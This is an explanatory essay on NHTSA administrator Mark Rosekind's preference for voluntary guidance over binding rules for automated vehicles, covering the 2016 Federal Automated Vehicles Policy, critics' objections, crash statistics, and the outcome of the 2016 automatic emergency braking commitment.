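# Criticism of Mark Rosekind's voluntary approach to regulating automated vehicles

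## What did Rosekind's agency ask of companies, and what could it have required?

Mark Rosekind headed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal agency that sets and enforces vehicle safety standards, from December 2014 to January 2017. He was a psychologist who had worked on fatigue at NASA and then served on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. Companies were then already testing self-driving cars on public roads, and hardly any federal standard covered how well such cars drove. NHTSA responded mainly with recommendations and with promises it negotiated with carmakers. The Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises Congress, wrote that NHTSA had broadened its approach beyond traditional rulemaking. The central document was NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (the "2016 Policy"), published in September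 2016. Six months earlier, 20 carmakers had promised to make automatic emergency braking, which brakes without waiting for the driver, standard on their cars.

Rosekind was an assertive regulator in other matters. In his first months he led major investigations of Fiat Chrysler and the airbag maker Takata. He deliberately chose guidance for automated driving because he thought binding rules would arrive too late and already be out of date.

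His main critics knew the agency well. Joan Claybrook had held his job from 1977 to 1981, according to NHTSA's list of past administrators. She was then president of the advocacy group Public Citizen from 1982 to January 2009 and, according to Public Citizen's *Joan Claybrook*, played a key role in persuading Congress to mandate air bags. Clarence Ditlow had run the Center for Auto Safety since 1976. Consumers Union and Ralph Nader had founded the Center in 1970 to speak for consumers on car safety. In *On Delays in National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) Rulemaking*, Ditlow (2013) told senators that NHTSA was a wonderful agency but "woefully underfunded, understaffed and outgunned by the industry it regulates". He died on 10 November 2016 (Center for Auto Safety, 2016), less than two months after the 2016 Policy came out.

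Consumer Watchdog, another advocacy group, took part through its executive director, Carmen Balber, and its privacy project director, John M. Simpson. In July 2016, before the Policy appeared, Claybrook, Ditlow, Balber, Simpson and colleagues signed a joint letter to Rosekind. They wanted NHTSA to set minimum safety requirements.

### The agency's powers

NHTSA gets its powers from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The Act's purpose, as stated in the United States Code's *Title 49* (2022), is to reduce traffic accidents and the resulting deaths and injuries, and Congress named safety standards as necessary for doing so. Every new vehicle covered by a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard must comply with it. Under the United States Code's *Standards* (2018), the section of Title 49 on making these standards, the Secretary of Transportation "shall prescribe" them,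 a task the Secretary delegates to NHTSA. Each standard must be practicable, meet a safety need, and be worded objectively.

The objectivity requirement is the difficult one for self-driving cars. In 1972 a federal appeals court interpreted it to mean that a compliance test must give identical results when the test conditions are exactly duplicated. A brake test can do this because the agency can measure stopping distance, set a limit in feet and describe the test conditions. A busy street with cyclists and pedestrians is much harder to duplicate. If the agency fixed the course so that dummy pedestrians always stepped out at the same spot, a manufacturer could program the car to slow down there without detecting anybody. NHTSA raised both problems in the 2016 Policy. It believed that it already had the authority to vary its tests to prevent such gaming, but suggested that Congress confirm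 this.

Under self-certification, manufacturers, not the government, certify that their vehicles meet the standards. NHTSA buys some new vehicles from dealers and tests them, choosing models and standards by risk because it cannot test everything, but it has no power to approve a vehicle before sale. As a result, NHTSA acknowledged, no specific federal legal barrier kept a company from selling a car with a self-driving system if the car had a conventional design and met the existing standards.

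With or without a standard, the agency had defect authority, the power to order a recall of vehicles that pose an unreasonable safety risk. In an enforcement bulletin that the Policy quotes, it insisted that this power also covered automated systems. The bulletin refers to technology that has caused crashes or injuries or has visibly failed, so the agency could use the power mainly after something had gone wrong. It had some room to act earlier, because it also counted a vulnerability as a defect if it posed an unreasonable risk.

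NHTSA could also require records and reports from manufacturers under the Act, both to check their compliance and to help it find defects. The agency wrote that this already gave it authority to make companies report the circumstances and possible causes of crashes involving their test vehicles, if it found such reports reasonable and practical. It also listed its power to gather data through special and general orders. So the agency had compulsory options well short of a full performance standard for self-driving cars, and it did not need Congress to use them.

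A company may ask the agency for an exemption to sell a vehicle that cannot meet a standard, such as a car with no steering wheel or brake pedal. It must show that the car is at least as safe overall as one that complies, and the exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year for up to two years. In 2015, Congress also allowed established manufacturers to test noncomplying vehicles on the road without petitioning, as long as they agreed not to sell them afterwards.

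NHTSA's mildest tool is the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), its five-star ratings, which inform buyers but require nothing of carmakers. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017), NHTSA's notice refusing a petition for a braking rule, describes how the agency had used NCAP for decades to encourage crash protection beyond what the standards require.

### How a rule differs from guidance

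To set a standard, NHTSA must go through rulemaking, which means publishing a proposal, taking public comments and then issuing a final decision. Anyone can petition for reconsideration within 45 days, and courts can review the standard. Guidance, which is an agency's published recommendations, can skip most of these steps. According to the Department of Transportation's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Overview*, there were two public meetings and an open docket for written comments before the 2016 Policy was published. Most of the Policy took effect on publication, before a further 60-day comment period. NHTSA conceded that not everyone interested had had a full opportunity to contribute.

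A standard binds every manufacturer of the vehicles it covers. Selling a car that does not meet it is illegal, and the manufacturer must recall such cars and fix them free of charge. The Act also provides for civil penalties. Where a standard exists, states may not keep a different rule on the same aspect of performance.

Section 24406 of the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act, signed on 4 December 2015, makes vehicle safety guidelines nonbinding. Under the United States Code, such guidelines confer no rights on any person, state or locality, and do not "operate to bind the Secretary or any person" to the approach they recommend. In any enforcement action, NHTSA must show a violation of the statute, a standard or some other law. It also cannot base a consent order, which is a negotiated settlement with a company, on departures from guidelines alone.

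An agency can sometimes pressure companies to follow nonbinding guidance by hinting that it will pursue those who ignore it. Congress took that option away from NHTSA nine months before the 2016 Policy. If a company ignored the guidance and its car turned out to be dangerous, NHTSA could still order a recall because of the danger, but there was no legal penalty for ignoring the guidance.

### The four parts of the 2016 Policy

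The agency specified which vehicles it meant using a scale from SAE International, which sets technical standards for the car and aerospace industries. At Level 0 the human driver does everything. At Level 1 the system sometimes helps with part of the driving. At Level 2 the system does parts of the driving while the human watches the road and does the rest. At Level 3 the system watches the road itself in some conditions, and the human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car drives itself without needing a human to take over, but only in certain places or conditions. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a person could.

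The Policy's main distinction was between Levels 2 and 3, because from Level 3 up the system monitors the road instead of the human driver. The Policy called vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 "highly automated vehicles". Much of the guidance was also meant for Level 2 systems, and NHTSA warned that drivers might come to trust these too much and stop supervising them. The guidance covered cars, trucks and buses, whether they were being tested or sold, and it also applied to technology firms and taxi fleets that had never built a car.

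The Policy's first part, the vehicle performance guidance, held the recommendations to companies and the safety assessment.

The second was a model policy for the states. It left them licensing, registration, traffic law, insurance and liability, and urged them to let the federal government alone regulate how the technology performs. It also sketched a permit system for road tests, with trained and licensed test operators and proof that the company could pay at least $5 million in damages. NHTSA stated that it did not intend states to turn its guidance into legal requirements, but under the model permit system a company would declare to the state that its test vehicles followed that guidance. The state could suspend permission if the company failed to keep to its own compliance plan. A state that adopted the model would therefore have given the recommendations some legal force, which they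 lacked at the federal level.

In the third part, NHTSA explained its existing tools and promised to use some of them faster. Companies can ask for a letter of interpretation, which explains how a current rule applies to a new design but cannot change the rule. Letters and exemptions had each taken several months to several years. The agency now aimed to answer simple questions about highly automated vehicles within 60 days and simple exemption requests within six months. The fourth part listed possible new powers, including government approval before sale, which the Department said it neither advocated nor opposed.

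### The safety assessment

The safety assessment was the nearest thing in the Policy to a test that companies had to face. For each automated system, NHTSA would ask the maker for a summary letter to its Office of the Chief Counsel, covering 15 areas:

- where and when the system is supposed to work (its "operational design domain")
- how it detects and responds to objects and events
- what it falls back on when something fails
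- how the company validated it
- system safety
- cybersecurity
- the interface with people inside and outside the car
- protection of occupants in a crash
- what the car does after a crash
- data recording and sharing
- privacy
- consumer education and training
- registration and certification
- compliance with federal, state and local laws
- ethical considerations

For each area, the company would tick one of three answers: meets the guidance, does not meet it, or not applicable. An authorized official would sign and date each answer, giving their name and title. NHTSA intended the signatures to ensure awareness and oversight inside the company. It asked for the letter at least four months before a new automated feature began testing on public roads. It also asked for a new letter for each significant update, including software that, for example, let cars already in use drive faster or on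 other kinds of road.

A company could tick "meets" without reaching any set level of performance. Most of the areas call for a "documented process" or good engineering practice, and the Department of Transportation said companies could choose their own methods as long as they met the objective. For validation, for example, companies were to develop their own tests and choose the mix of simulation, test-track and road testing. They could have an outside party run the tests but did not have to.

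The guidance was more concrete about driving skills. It listed 28, from merging at high speed to yielding to pedestrians at crossings, but set no pass mark for them. NHTSA had adapted the list from work at the University of California, Berkeley, where the researchers called their own list "necessary, but by no means sufficient" for driving in public. Each company would still judge which skills applied to its system and write down its reasons for leaving any out.

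If a company ticked "does not meet", the agency might ask for more detail, but nothing else followed. The four months gave NHTSA notice, but the Policy contained no provision for halting a test because of what the letter said, or for holding a company back while the agency read it.

The safety assessment was not yet in effect when the Policy came out. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires a review before a federal agency collects information of this kind, and NHTSA first had to finish that review and publish a notice. The provisions on recording and sharing data were on hold for the same reason. Companies already testing on public roads would have four months from the end of the review to send their letters. The trucking magazine Land Line reported that the assessment remained voluntary under the revised guidelines that followed, and that there was no mechanism to compel one.

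NHTSA wrote of its recommendations, "This Guidance is not mandatory," and added that it might later propose to make some elements "mandatory and binding through future regulatory actions". In its list of next steps, the agency planned a rule that would require companies to submit the safety assessment letter, though a company could still have answered "does not meet". It would also consider compulsory registration for anyone testing highly automated vehicles, and a new standard for cars without controls for a human driver.

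## Why did Rosekind prefer guidance to rules?

In 2016, Rosekind argued publicly several times, often to industry audiences, that rules take too long to write, that rules about software are out of date by the time they arrive, and that people die while regulators hold back safer cars. He still wanted NHTSA to have rules eventually, and said in a San Francisco speech on 20 July 2016, published in NHTSA's *Remarks* (2016), that regulations on highly automated vehicles would come "without question". He and his critics therefore disagreed mostly about when to regulate and how to protect the public until then.

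### Rules take years

Rosekind told the San Francisco audience that NHTSA usually let carmakers introduce a technology, waited until it had proved itself and the designs had converged, and only then wrote a standard. He said that recent rules on enhanced air bags, rear-view cameras and electronic stability control had taken six, eight and ten years. (Stability control brakes individual wheels to help a driver who is losing control.) Four months earlier, in Dearborn, Michigan, Rosekind (2016) had doubted that the "careful, complex, far-from-rapid processes" of formal regulation suited fast-moving technology.

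His critics drew the opposite lesson from stability control. They pointed out that it had been on sale since 1995, but ten years later it was standard on only 29% of new vehicles. It reached the rest after NHTSA required it.

The record does not fully support either side. Congress ordered a stability control rule in 2005. NHTSA proposed one for light vehicles in September 2006 and finished it seven months later, in April 2007, according to *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a 2017 history of the agency by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst. Carmakers then had until model year 2012 to fit the system to nearly every light vehicle. Rosekind did not say when his ten years began or which rule he meant, and NHTSA had also issued a separate standard for truck tractors and large buses, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems for Heavy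 Vehicles* (2015).

The rear camera rule was slow, but much of the delay was political. Congress asked for it in 2008 and allowed three years. NHTSA's parent department published a proposal in December 2010 and sent its final draft to the White House budget office in November 2011, where, Public Citizen complained, it sat for 19 months. The department extended its own deadline three times. The rule came out on 31 March 2014, the day before the administration was due to defend the delay in court, according to Public Citizen's *Government Finally Issues Rear Visibility Safety Rule for Vehicles, Will Save Lives* (2014). Rosekind was right that a rule could stall like this, but this one stalled within the administration he served, which could have moved it faster.

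The critics' version has a weakness too, because stability control was already spreading quickly before the rule. In its analysis of the rule, NHTSA (2007) reported that the share of new vehicles with the system had risen from 10% in model year 2003 to 29% in 2006, and that carmakers planned to reach 71% by 2011. In the rule, NHTSA (2007) estimated that stability control on all light vehicles would prevent 5,300 to 9,600 deaths a year, but it attributed only 1,547 to 2,534 of these to the rule.

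Mashaw and Harfst think even that was generous, because it assumes that carmakers would have stopped at 71%. Ford had already announced that it would fit the system to all its cars, and 98% of existing systems met the new standard. Projecting the trend forward, they estimate that the industry would have reached full adoption between 2012 and 2015 without a rule, so the mandate would have brought that forward by three years at most. Three years may be too low, because carmakers submitted their plans in the summer of 2006, a year after Congress had ordered the rule, and some of the 71% may have been due to a mandate they knew was coming.

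A mandate may matter more for other technologies. Mashaw and Harfst cite one insurance-industry estimate that federal mandates could speed the spread of crash-avoidance systems by up to six years, and another that a mandate for forward collision warnings could have saved 15 years. They also give an economic reason to expect slow adoption. An air bag protects the car's occupants, so the buyer gets nearly all of the benefit. A car that avoids crashes also protects cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers, who pay nothing towards it, so buyers left to themselves will tend to buy too little of this protection.

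Stability control is an awkward comparison for self-driving cars. It shows how fast a proven device spreads with and without a mandate. Claybrook and her allies wanted NHTSA to set a minimum level of safety for the self-driving systems that companies chose to sell, not to require such a system in every car. NHTSA could have set that minimum without waiting for the technology to spread.

### How the courts turned NHTSA away from rules

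NHTSA had been reluctant to write rules for decades before Rosekind's tenure. Congress had created the agency to force carmakers to adopt safety technology they would not have pursued themselves. Companies sued over its rules, and by Mashaw and Harfst's count, NHTSA lost six of the ten cases between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology worked, which is hard to supply when hardly any cars have it yet.

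Truck brakes are an example. In 1970 NHTSA announced that it would require heavy vehicles to stop from 60 miles per hour within 216 feet without locking their wheels. It expected manufacturers to use antilock brakes, then common on aircraft but not on trucks. A federal appeals court ruled in 1978 that the agency first needed better data on the reliability of antilock systems in use. In response, American manufacturers stopped developing them. One supplier's output fell from about 180,000 units a year before the ruling to about 500 in 1984. The evidence the court wanted could now come only from abroad, and NHTSA did not adopt a new antilock standard until 1995, after large numbers of trucks in Europe and Australia had antilock brakes.

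NHTSA drew a similar lesson from public anger. Many 1974 models had a device that kept them from starting until the people in front had buckled their seat belts. So many drivers complained to Congress that it banned the device. Recalls met far less resistance. Courts let NHTSA prove a defect by showing more than a trivial number of failures in a safety-related part, without establishing the cause or pointing to a single crash. By the mid-1980s the agency was ordering many recalls and writing few rules. When Congress pushed it back into rulemaking around 2000, the agency mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing, so they had little reason to sue.

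The 2016 Policy continued an old habit at NHTSA. Mashaw and Harfst are sympathetic to the agency and describe it as a resourceful survivor, but they suspect that it "may have overlearned the lessons of the past". From the mid-1980s to 2015, NHTSA lost only one court case over a rule, and the plaintiffs in that case wanted the rule to be stronger. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agency had stopped writing the kind of rule that carmakers would fight. The two scholars did not want immediate standards for self-driving cars either. They thought only "the foolhardiest observer" would advance a rulemaking agenda so early, though they doubted that voluntary methods could wholly replace binding ones.

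### Rules about software go stale

Rosekind argued that automated vehicles would change faster than NHTSA could write rules for them. In his most quoted remark on the subject, at an industry conference near Detroit in June 2016, he said that the industry "is on version 238.32 by the time we get regulations out", according to Fortune's *New Federal Guidelines for Self-Driving Cars Coming This July*. In San Francisco he said that a company could now change a car in the next minute by sending it new software, so any rule NHTSA wrote would probably be "woefully irrelevant" when it took effect. He repeated the point to a Senate subcommittee in November and added that relying on rulemaking alone would "stymie innovation" (Rosekind, 2016, *DOT and NHTSA's Efforts to Accelerate the Safe Deployment of Automated Vehicle Technologies*).

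This is a good argument against a design standard, which prescribes a particular part or method. If NHTSA had required a certain type of sensor in 2016, engineers might have been stuck with it long after they had found a better one. A performance standard sets a required result and leaves the method open. NHTSA's truck brake rule was a performance standard, and its original target lasted remarkably well. When the agency tightened stopping distances for tractor-trailers in 2009, it in effect required nearly all of them to meet the distance it had first proposed in 1971. An old performance minimum also does limited harm. It becomes too easy to pass as cars improve, but it still keeps out the worst ones.

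Rosekind accepted some of this in the same testimony, telling senators that performance-based standards could allow innovation while maintaining safety. He could have defended himself better by pointing out that even a performance standard contains assumptions about the vehicle, and that NHTSA's existing standards assumed a human driver. In his Dearborn speech he described a government study that had found few obstacles in those standards for automated cars of conventional design, but potentially major ones for cars without the usual controls. Google had run into this problem with a car that had no steering wheel or pedals, because many standards require equipment to be near "the driver". NHTSA also pointed out in the 2016 Policy that a manufacturer can program a car to pass a predictable test. Toyota told the agency that it was too soon to set minimum performance requirements for automated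 driving.

But NHTSA had made the same argument about much simpler technology before Rosekind arrived, so fear of obsolescence does not explain everything. To limit distraction, it proposed in 2012 that no task on a built-in screen should require a driver to look away from the road for more than two seconds at a time or 12 seconds in total. A tester could apply these performance limits to any screen, but NHTSA still made them voluntary. It argued that a static rule could not keep up with the technology, that the agency needed more research on the benefits, and that different drivers would produce different test results.

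Researchers have since shown how to test a self-driving system without prescribing its design. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had only six of the 14 driving skills they tested for, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A regulator could run tests like these on version 239 as easily as on version 238. But this work came ten years after Rosekind's speeches, and it is hard to say whether NHTSA could have devised anything as good in 2016.

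### Delay costs lives

Rosekind based his moral case on road deaths and human error. He put the number of people killed on American roads in 2015 at 35,200 in July and at 35,092 in his Senate testimony, and he attributed 94 percent of crashes to human choice or error. If automation could account for all those errors, he said in San Francisco, it could potentially prevent 19 of every 20 crashes or make them less severe. He said regulators could not "stand idly by while we wait for the perfect". He was speaking about three weeks after the news of a fatal crash in a Tesla on Autopilot, and he promised that no single incident would derail the department's work.

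Claybrook, Ditlow, Balber and Simpson replied in their joint letter of 28 July that his choice between acting now and waiting for perfection was a "false dichotomy". They had asked for thorough testing and minimum performance standards, set in a public rulemaking, before such technology went on sale. Their objection is fair, since a car can meet a minimum standard and still be far from perfect. They also wanted to see the data behind the claim about 19 crashes in 20.

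The data came from a survey of crashes between July 2005 and December 2007. Investigators went to the scene, interviewed the people involved and inspected the vehicles. According to NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), they included only crashes that happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, brought out an ambulance, and left at least one car or other light vehicle needing a tow. For each crash they normally chose one "critical reason", usually the last thing to go wrong. In 94% of the 5,470 crashes, weighted to represent the whole country, the critical reason was something the driver did or failed to do. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), the summary behind Rosekind's figure, warns that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash".

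One of the survey's cases shows why the warning matters. A woman driving a pickup truck in heavy rain lost control while overtaking a minivan and hit a concrete barrier. The truck's rear tires had almost no tread left. The investigators listed the tires and the wet road as associated factors but recorded the critical reason as a driver error, going too fast for the conditions. Better tires might have prevented the crash even with the same driver.

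Rosekind also claimed more than the figure supported. In Dearborn he applied it to fatal crashes, which the survey had not singled out. Getting from 94% to 19 crashes in 20 also requires assuming that a computer would make no mistakes of its own. About 41% of the driver errors were failures to notice something, and another 33% were bad decisions, such as misjudging a gap in traffic. A computer can also fail to detect a pedestrian or misjudge a gap, though it will not get drunk or fall asleep.

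The number stayed in official use for years. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of Rosekind's former agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, called it misleading and "dangerous", saying it relieved everyone except drivers of responsibility. Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reported that NHTSA promised to change the wording on its website, and Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022) reported that the agency removed the figure from its materials within days.

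Without the 94%, the argument depends on how safe automated cars are. Suppose they drove 10% of all miles, and that deaths are proportional to miles. Human drivers would have had about 3,500 of the 35,092 deaths on those miles. If automated cars were twice as safe, they would prevent about 1,750 deaths a year. If they were 20% more dangerous, they would add about 700. Getting them onto the road sooner is a good policy only if they are safer than human drivers, so a regulator who wants to hurry needs some way to know whether they are.

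The number of lives saved also depends on the share of miles that automated cars drive, and in 2016 companies were still running test fleets. If automated cars had driven one mile in 10,000, making them twice as safe as people would have avoided about two deaths a year, so a short wait for a standard would have directly caused few additional deaths. Rosekind made a better argument for early driving when he said that each new human driver repeats the mistakes of thousands before, while the lesson from one automated car's mistake could go to every other automated car.

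Rosekind did not think it would be enough for automated vehicles to match human drivers. "Equivalency is not good enough", he said in San Francisco, and he asked whether the cars should be two, five or ten times safer. In June he had said, "I'd say start at two times". This was close to what the critics wanted, which was a minimum level of safety defined by results. But the 2016 Policy contained no such number. Rosekind admitted that he did not know how to measure that level of safety, and he asked developers, academics and safety advocates to suggest metrics.

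### How safe driverless cars have turned out to be

Much better evidence now exists, nearly all of it about Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared the taxis' crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same places. Companies had to report even trivial bumps to NHTSA, so the researchers first removed crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate, with 81% fewer injury crashes.

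A 68% reduction makes the cars about three times as safe by this measure, well above Rosekind's "two times". The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, which would not have met his threshold. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

Other measures are consistent with the overall result. Waymo (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles, through March 2026. Insurance claims are useful because they do not depend on deciding which crashes a person would have reported. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with only the newest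 human-driven cars, many of which had modern driver assistance.

The other companies are much harder to judge. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox, but neither company published its mileage, so nobody could calculate a crash rate. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoided this problem by comparing the types of crash instead of their frequency. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle rear-ended them. But Waymo accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes in the sample, and comparing crash types cannot show whether a company's cars crash too often.

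Rosekind was therefore right that automated cars could become much safer than human drivers, and Waymo achieved this while no federal standard covered how well its cars drove. But a minimum standard that required cars to match human drivers might not have slowed Waymo down, since its crash rate is a third of the human rate. Rosekind asked his San Francisco audience how safe is safe enough, but crash rates cannot help answer that question for Waymo's competitors, because federal rules require them to report their crashes but not their miles. IIHS could calculate Waymo's rate only because the company volunteered its mileage.

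## Was the automatic braking agreement an adequate substitute for a rule?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the best test of Rosekind's approach because, unlike self-driving technology, it was already on sale when he chose a voluntary agreement over a standard. NHTSA had been testing it since 2010. Carmakers made their promise in March 2016 and the last deadline passed in August 2026, so both sides' predictions can now be compared with what happened.

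### The principles and the petition

On 15 January 2016 the Department of Transportation announced that it was working with carmakers on four "Proactive Safety Principles". They covered preventive safety work, better analysis of the early warning reports that companies must file about possible defects, higher repair rates in recalls, and cybersecurity. The same day, in the Center for Auto Safety's *Former NHTSA Administrator Joan Claybrook Criticizes DOT-Auto Makers Safety Deal* (2016), Claybrook called the principles "toothless" and wrote that nothing stopped the industry from ignoring them.

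She also argued that NHTSA did not need the industry's agreement for most of this. It could fine companies that filed late or confusing reports and make the reports public. In her view, recalls would work better if companies announced them promptly and put replacement parts ahead of new-car production. Congress had just authorized cybersecurity research with other federal agencies, and she wanted NHTSA to do it independently of the industry.

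Claybrook argued for binding rules by citing NHTSA's estimate that its standards had prevented more than 600,000 deaths. The estimate overstates the rules' effect because it covers lives saved by safety technologies from 1960 to 2012, a period that begins before NHTSA existed, and because carmakers would have fitted some of the equipment without a rule, as they were doing with stability control.

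Her larger complaint was that NHTSA was negotiating a voluntary AEB standard with the same companies when it could have written a binding one. Two days earlier, she had joined the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog in petitioning the agency to require three functions on all light vehicles. Forward collision warning alerts the driver. Crash imminent braking applies the brakes if the driver does nothing, and dynamic brake support adds force if the driver brakes too gently. According to NHTSA's summary, the petitioners considered all three mature enough for a standard. In October 2015, the agency had agreed to begin a rulemaking for the same three functions on heavy vehicles.

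The petitioners worried mainly that the standard would be weak, because they expected the companies negotiating it to settle on what the least capable of them could manage. They also objected that the talks left out consumers and parts suppliers and, unlike a rulemaking, did not require NHTSA to publish its estimates of costs and lives saved. A rule would cover every car, and they thought it would make the equipment cheaper than it was as an option. NHTSA could also enforce a rule, whereas a company could quietly break a promise. After the scandals over General Motors ignition switches and Takata air bags, they thought NHTSA could keep the public's confidence only by following the legal process.

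### What the carmakers promised

NHTSA and IIHS, which car insurers fund, announced the braking commitment on 17 March 2016. Twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the US market took part, according to IIHS (2016). They pledged to make automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard on virtually all vehicles up to 8,500 pounds by 1 September 2022, and on those between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, such as large pickups and vans, by 1 September 2025.

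The companies' commitments, which Beuse (2016) placed in NHTSA's public docket in *Docket Submission of Commitments to Advancing Automatic Emergency Braking Technology*, are looser than "virtually all" suggests. Each company promised to equip 95% of the vehicles it made in the 12 months after each deadline with automatic braking. It could exclude police and emergency vehicles and models it was about to redesign or drop, and it had until 2024 to equip cars with manual transmissions.

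The braking test was easy to pass. A car approached a stationary vehicle five times at 12 mph and five times at 24 mph. It passed if it slowed by more than 10 mph on average at either speed, or by more than 5 mph at both. A car could pass by slowing from 12 mph to just under 2, even if it did not brake at all in the faster test. It could also pass by hitting the stationary vehicle at almost 19 mph in the faster test and almost 7 mph in the slower one. The commitment also required a forward collision warning, but not dynamic brake support or a test with pedestrians.

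Ditlow called the deal "inadequate, unenforceable and expensive" in the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Calls NHTSA-Auto Industry Secret Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Deal a Safety Sellout* (2016). He argued that hitting a parked car at 12 mph is equivalent to hitting a barrier at 6 mph, and that nobody dies in such a crash. He wanted a test at 40 mph. He also complained that companies could charge whatever they liked for AEB as an option until 2022. This objection is weaker, because they could have done the same while waiting for a rule to take effect.

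In Consumer Watchdog's *January 12, 2016 Petition Requesting AEB Rulemaking* (2016), a letter of 23 May, Ditlow, Claybrook and the group's Harvey Rosenfield reminded Rosekind that Congress had created NHTSA after concluding that voluntary standards had "largely failed". They wrote that many 2016 Hondas already on sale could stop from 40 mph before hitting a stationary vehicle, and predicted that the agreement's weaker targets would "freeze" the technology at a low level for a decade. They were wrong to complain that the agreement did not specify what companies would report, because each company had promised to file a public report every year on the share of its vehicles that complied.

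Claybrook and Ditlow both called the talks secret. NHTSA answered that it had put minutes of the meetings in a public docket and had met several consumer groups, including Public Citizen and Consumer Watchdog, on 29 January 2016. "Secret" was therefore an exaggeration, but the consumer groups were hardly participants. NHTSA mentioned no other meeting with them, and this one took place three days before its sixth session with the industry. Its list of attendees at the negotiations has 16 car companies, two industry associations, IIHS and the Canadian transport department, but no consumer group.

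### The lawsuit and the denial

By law NHTSA had to grant or deny the petition within 120 days, by 12 May 2016. It did neither, and the petitioners sued on 23 November. The complaint named Rosekind as a defendant, and an account of the case carried by Consumer Watchdog remarked that a former head of the agency was suing the current one. According to Public Citizen's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* (2016), the petitioners asked the court only to order a decision within 30 days, so the suit could not have won them a braking rule.

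NHTSA denied the petition in a notice dated 18 January 2017, the month Rosekind left. Raymond Posten, the associate administrator for rulemaking, signed the notice. The denial was "without prejudice", so the petitioners could try again.

NHTSA argued that the commitment, together with its own NCAP ratings and those of private organizations, would bring benefits "substantially similar" to those of a rule, and that the petitioners had not shown otherwise. They had tried to in their May letter, citing a 2014 NHTSA study which estimated that crash imminent braking would save 40 lives a year and that dynamic brake support, which the commitment left out, would save 25. NHTSA relied on its ratings to encourage carmakers to adopt dynamic brake support, but it did not estimate how many would.

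The agency also saw no evidence of a market failure, which federal agencies are supposed to identify before they regulate. Carmakers were already offering AEB, it said, and the ratings and the commitment would spread it further. This reasoning addresses whether a car has AEB but not how well it works. A buyer who reads "automatic braking" in a brochure cannot tell whether the system stops the car from 40 mph or slows it from 12 mph to 2. The petitioners had complained in May that nobody had to put the stopping speed on the window sticker.

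NHTSA had a stronger argument about timing. It expected a rule to make AEB standard as much as three years later than the commitment would, and possibly later still. IIHS had estimated that the three years gained would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries. The petitioners did not believe that speed was the real reason. They quoted Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx, who had said a rulemaking would take "three to four years", and pointed out that the commitment gave carmakers more than six. But Foxx's figure covers only writing a rule, and carmakers then need time to comply. NHTSA gave them about five years in the rule it eventually issued. Adding five years to Foxx's three or four gives 2024 or 2025, which fits the agency's estimate of 2025 as the earliest realistic date.

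However, the 28,000 crashes were a good reason to make the agreement, not a reason to refuse a rule. The carmakers accepted in their commitments that NHTSA might pursue other initiatives to improve AEB. The agency could therefore have made the agreement, gained the three years, and begun a rulemaking on higher speeds at the same time.

NHTSA's limited resources were a better reason not to begin a rulemaking. The agency wanted to prioritize automatic emergency braking on heavy vehicles and a rule on cars that exchange radio messages to avoid collisions. Ditlow himself had told senators that NHTSA was understaffed. NHTSA added that it would monitor the carmakers and could still begin a rulemaking later.

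### What the carmakers delivered

All 20 companies kept their promise. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they met the target for lighter vehicles several years ago. Only five make vehicles in the heavier class for the US market. Stellantis, the last of the five to meet the target for that class, fitted automatic emergency braking to every such vehicle it built in the year to 31 August 2026.

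Claybrook had warned that a company could sign the agreement and then secretly stop complying. None is known to have done so, but the evidence consists of the carmakers' own filings, and IIHS helped broker the deal it was judging. It is harder to say how much of the spread of AEB the commitment caused. In 2016 the petitioners pointed out that Volvo planned to have AEB on all its models by 2018 and Toyota on 25 of its 30 models by 2017. They cited this as proof that the targets were too weak, but it also suggests that much of the industry would have installed some form of AEB without a promise or a rule.

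Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has prevented many crashes. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which made AEB compulsory, cites IIHS estimates that AEB cuts front-to-rear crashes by 50% and that versions able to detect pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. Ditlow's prediction that the agreement would at best reduce property damage was too pessimistic. But these estimates are for the systems carmakers installed, which were often much better than the commitment required.

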